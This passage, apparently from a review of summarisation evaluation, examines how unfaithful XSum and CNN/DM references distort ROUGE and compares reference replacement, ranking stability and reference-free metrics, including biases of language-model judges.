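| Classifier also trained on the annotations | 37.31 | 31.7% |

When the classifier chose among four systems' summaries for each article, faithful summaries became more common and ROUGE-1 fell by about 2.5 points. The drop is weak evidence that ROUGE penalises consistency, because three of the systems had much lower ROUGE scores than the fourth. Picking a system at random for each article would have given a ROUGE-1 of about 32.9. The classifier that also learned from the annotators' labels found faithful summaries just as well, and ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.1 points, so most of the original loss was avoidable.

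Harary and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by changing how a single model wrote instead of switching between systems. Their steering method makes a next word less likely if a factuality model judges that it would make the sentence unsupported. They also tried context-aware decoding, which favours words that become more likely when the model can see the document. The table gives the percentage of sentences that a separate factuality model judged to be supported, and ROUGE-L out of 100.

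| LLaMA model and method | XSum supported | XSum ROUGE-L | CNN/DM supported | CNN/DM ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, normal | 66.7% | 14.4 | 71.7% | 18.9 |
| 1 billion, steering | 74.8% | 13.6 | 79.2% | 19.8 |
| 1 billion, context-aware decoding | 70.1% | 12.4 | 75.5% | 20.4 |
| 3 billion, normal | 76.2% | 14.3 | 80.1% | 18.9 |
| 3 billion, steering | 82.4% | 14.1 | 85.8% | 19.0 |
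| 8 billion, normal | 81.5% | 14.9 | 87.9% | 19.0 |
| 8 billion, steering | 87.0% | 14.5 | 90.8% | 18.9 |

With the smallest model, both methods made the summaries more consistent on both datasets, but ROUGE-L fell on XSum and rose on CNN/DM. Harary and colleagues attribute the difference to the references. CNN/DM references are mostly faithful, so removing an invented detail brings a summary closer to them, while XSum references often contain outside details themselves.

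The explanation fits, but the effect shrinks as the models get larger. At 8 billion parameters, ROUGE-L fell by 0.4 points on XSum and hardly moved on CNN/DM. At 3 billion, neither change was much larger than the standard error of 0.1 on each score. Other results do not fit the pattern. A slower method, which completes the whole summary before judging each next word, lowered ROUGE-L on both datasets. Among the OLMo models, another family that Harary and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter version was far more consistent than the 1-billion version and had a lower ROUGE-L on both datasets. Something besides inconsistent references, perhaps wording or length, also affected these scores.

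The ROUGE gap between generations of systems is much larger than any of these changes. In 2020, BertS2S had a ROUGE-L of 31.27 on 500 XSum articles. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Harary and colleagues tested got 14.9 on 2,500 articles from the same test set. Much of the difference must be style, because BertS2S had trained on 204,000 BBC introductions and the LLaMA model received only an instruction. ROUGE still ranks BertS2S higher, although the LLaMA model was almost certainly more factually consistent.

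### Scores for different kinds of reference

Tejaswin and colleagues tested the effect by grouping the references instead of the systems. They scored the output of 27 systems (seven on Gigaword, 11 on CNN/DM and nine on XSum) and averaged the scores separately for each of their six classes of reference.

The systems scored lowest on Gigaword's incomplete or irrelevant references, whichever metric the researchers used. One rugby story, for example, is paired with the reference "London testing, please ignore," which no reasonable headline for the story would resemble. Such pairs lower every system's average.

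By contrast, systems on CNN/DM and XSum scored about as well on references with missing entities or concepts as on clean references that paraphrase the article. Tejaswin and colleagues attribute this to the length of the references. A CNN/DM reference has about 54 words, seven times as many as a Gigaword headline, so one or two unsupported facts are a small part of it and the rest can still match the system's summary.

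This explanation is weaker for XSum, whose references have about 21 words. Many of the XSum systems may instead have trained on XSum and become good at guessing the missing details, or at least at reproducing the phrases around them. In the Mill Road example, a system gets credit for the five words "by a gang armed with" even though it guesses the wrong weapon. The averages can't separate these explanations, because they combine systems that guess with systems that don't.

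How closely a reference followed the article's wording affected scores at least as much as its factual consistency did. On both Gigaword and CNN/DM, systems scored highest on references that copy the source document, lower on paraphrases and lowest on references that require inference. But the CNN/DM summaries were similarly consistent across the three classes, as measured by FactCC. The metrics also agreed best with human judgement on the copied references. A system can therefore score badly against a consistent reference because the reference's wording differs from the article's.

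Human scoring can have the same weakness as ROUGE. Tejaswin and colleagues compared the metrics with pyramid scores, for which people list the facts in a reference and count how many each summary contains. A summary loses points for leaving out one of these facts even if the fact isn't in the source document. Tejaswin and colleagues suggest that the scoring should also consider whether the reference is faithful to the source.

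### Replacing the references

A more direct test of the references' effect is to change only the references and keep the articles, systems and human ratings the same. Zhang and colleagues did this on XSum, computing ROUGE-L against summaries they had commissioned from freelance writers. Systems that scored higher on ROUGE-L tended to be slightly less faithful when the original references were used, but the relationship became clearly positive with the freelancers' summaries. They plot this result but don't report the new correlation.

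*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic evaluation, cites this result among several showing that a metric's agreement with human judgements depends on the reference. Another of these results concerns summaries of medical consultations, so the problem also occurs outside news.

The freelancers' summaries differ from the original references in length as well as consistency. The freelancers had also seen the opening sentence that XSum removes, so in a case like Mill Road they could mention Ashford or the gang, while a system working from the shortened document could not. ROUGE-L still agreed better with the raters' judgements when these summaries replaced the originals as references.

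*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* has the most complete figures. It reuses the human ratings from the 2023 study and from *SummEval*, a set of ratings of CNN/DM summaries, and adds new references written by two language models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B. The table gives Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and the human ratings.

| Human rating | Articles | Original references | Written by Qwen | Written by Llama |
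|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | XSum | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Relevance | CNN/DM | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Relevance | *SummEval* | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Coherence | XSum | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Coherence | CNN/DM | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | *SummEval* | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

(The original figures for relevance and coherence differ slightly from those of Zhang and colleagues, presumably because the two teams computed ROUGE differently.)

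The largest gain was for relevance on XSum, where the share of system pairs that ROUGE-L and the raters put in the same order rose from about 63% to 85% with Qwen's references. The gains were smaller on CNN/DM, as expected if its original references were better. Agreement on coherence got worse on XSum, which makes sense because the original XSum references are well written.

The study did not test agreement with faithfulness ratings, so it can't show directly that the new references are better for judging consistency. It is also biased, because many of the rated systems were large language models, which raters tended to like, and references written by a language model probably resemble those systems' summaries in style. Some of the improved agreement may come from that resemblance. The researchers averaged over two reference-writing models to limit any advantage for systems from the same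 family, but both are language models.

Changing the references also changed the ranking of systems. The researchers scored 21 systems against the new references with BERTScore, and Pegasus averaged 62.1 out of 100, while TinyLlama, a general-purpose model with only 1.1 billion parameters, averaged 67.6. With the original references, metrics had generally ranked fine-tuned systems like Pegasus above general-purpose language models. Pegasus may now be at a disadvantage because it writes like the original references, a similarity that used to help its scores.

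In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) deliberately degraded the references by replacing a growing share of them, each with three random sentences from its source document. They measured how well ROUGE-1's ranking of systems still matched human ratings of relevance. On a set of long research papers, averaged over 20 random draws, ROUGE-1 was sensitive to the replacements. They repeated the test on other datasets and with the first or last three sentences of the document.

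The replacement references in the experiment were sentences copied from the source documents, so they were probably more consistent than most scraped references. They were bad because they missed the main points. The experiment is often relevant to discussions of bad references, but it does not test inconsistency. ROUGE can fail even when the references are entirely faithful, and replacing inconsistent references with just any supported text would not repair a benchmark.

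In *References Matter*, the scraped CNN/DM references scored low against ten crowd-written summaries of each article mainly on measures of shared words. By BERTScore, they were about as close to the crowd's summaries as the output of recent language models was. BLEURT scored them above nearly all the systems from 2017 to 2019 but below all four recent language models. The scraped references seem to differ from the crowd's summaries more in wording than in meaning, so ROUGE probably exaggerates how unusual their content is.

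None of these experiments changes only the unsupported details, because the freelancers, crowd workers and language models all wrote new summaries with different content, length and style. The minimally edited references in FIB, the benchmark from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, would allow a much cleaner comparison. Researchers could score the same systems against the 500 XSum references before and after editing, and any change in the ranking would come from the removal of unsupported content and the shorter references that result.

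### Rankings change between good references too

Even good references give different rankings, because competent people choose different content and words. *References Matter* measured this effect. For each article, the researchers picked one human-written summary at random as the reference, ranked the systems by a metric, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings.

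| Metric | 20 systems on CNN/DM articles | Four systems on *GUMSum* |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 |

ROUGE-1 ranked about 75% of the pairs of CNN/DM systems in the same order with two different sets of references. Some pairs of rankings had a negative correlation. The writers of the *GUMSum* summaries had strict instructions to leave out anything that was not in the text, but ROUGE rankings were no more stable there. The *GUMSum* figures are rough, though, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by a third.

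When the researchers scored one person's summary of an article against the other people's summaries, the ROUGE-1 score depended heavily on whose summary it was. On the CNN/DM articles, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring person averaged about 35 points, compared with less than 20 between the best and worst system.

On the CNN/DM articles, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to give rankings as stable as BERTScore gave with one. CNN/DM and XSum have only one reference per article, so part of the disagreement between ROUGE and human raters on these benchmarks would remain even if every reference were perfectly consistent.

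Differences in taste between writers partly average out over a large test set, since one journalist's choice of words helps one system and the next journalist's helps another. Unsupported details in XSum do not average out, because nearly every article has lost its opening sentence and nearly every reference restores it. Systems that add plausible names and places therefore score higher on average, however many articles the test set contains.

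The 0.72 correlation with relevance on CNN/DM shows that a single, imperfect reference can still be useful. ROUGE-L measures whether a summary has much the same content as the highlights, which on CNN/DM are mostly drawn from the article. Using ROUGE-L to compare systems' consistency is much riskier, particularly now that the best systems rarely make the obvious errors that distinguished the systems of 2020.

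### What researchers use now

ROUGE remains the standard metric. *References Matter* surveyed papers with "summary" or a related word in the title from three language-technology conferences, ACL, EMNLP and INLG, in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appeared in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. These figures slightly understate researchers' preference for the two metrics, because some of the papers did not evaluate any system. Papers that used a language model as a judge gave it no reference in 66% of cases.

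The two old datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, were already the most popular when the audits appeared. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 papers from 2021 that proposed new summarisation methods. Those papers used 27 datasets between them, and five used CNN/DM while four used XSum.

More recent studies use the datasets in different ways:

- Harary and colleagues tested on 2,500 articles from each in 2025. They judged consistency without the references, and used ROUGE-L against the references as one check that the summaries had not become worse in other ways.
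- *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* took 500 articles from each and discarded the references. It added 500 BBC articles from early 2024, because models may have seen the older ones in training.
- Other work from 2025 and 2026 uses the articles to generate new training data, or the 2020 annotations to test automatic judges.

Researchers are thus still using the articles while moving away from the references. The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues uses neither dataset, although summarisation research is growing. They counted 278 papers on the subject at six leading venues in 2025, up from 110 in 2020.

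Dropping the XSum references does not fully fix the benchmark, because its source documents still lack their opening sentences. A system asked to summarise the Mill Road document can't report the attack and may produce a vague but faithful sentence. Scores on these documents partly measure how a system handles missing context, which may be worth testing but is different from summarising a complete news story.

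### Weaknesses of metrics that need no reference

A reference-free metric gives a summary no credit for matching a journalist's unsupported detail, but its simplest weakness is that a system can score well by copying. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that returns this sentence would get an excellent entailment score even if the sentence is unimportant. They recommend using such a metric together with a reference-based one like ROUGE.

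Language models that score a summary by its probability have a similar problem. The models tested on FIB scored copied sentences higher than consistent CNN/DM references.

Other reference-free metrics measure relevance. Gigant and colleagues built one that splits the document and the summary into short word fragments, looks in the summary for the document's most distinctive runs of three fragments, and penalises summaries that are too long for the document. They compared it with ROUGE-1 and with relevance judgements from a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives each method's rank correlation with human ratings of relevance across systems.

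| Method | CNN/DM articles | Research papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gigant and colleagues' metric | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Language model as judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 and their metric combined | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-1 and the judge combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The judge did much better than ROUGE-1 on the CNN/DM articles, where the references are scraped highlights, but worse on the two sets of long documents. Combining ROUGE-1 with either reference-free method gave good results on all the datasets. The long-document results come from only 12 systems and 18 documents per dataset, so the ranking of methods there could easily change.

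These correlations concern relevance, and a metric that judges relevance well may be useless for judging consistency. Across individual summaries of CNN/DM articles, the metric that Gigant and colleagues built had a correlation of 0.24 with relevance but only 0.03 with consistency. It correlated more strongly with summary length (0.32) than with either, even though it penalises long summaries. On government reports, its correlation with consistency was −0.30.

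Liu and colleagues report that language models used as judges tend to favour a summary because of its position in the prompt, and to favour their own output. The researchers had five models judge summaries written by people and by the same five models, and excluded each model's judgements of its own summaries. The models preferred the human summary to a model's in 70% to 95% of the remaining comparisons, close to the 66% to 90% among human raters. When the researchers included the models' judgements of their own summaries, some comparisons between people and models reversed.

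When a benchmark uses a language model's judgement instead of scraped references, systems no longer score higher for guessing a journalist's details, but they may score higher for writing like the model that judges them. Current studies often reduce this risk by splitting the evaluation. The study of small language models, for example, measures relevance and coherence with BERTScore against new references, and uses a separate factuality model to check each summary against its article.
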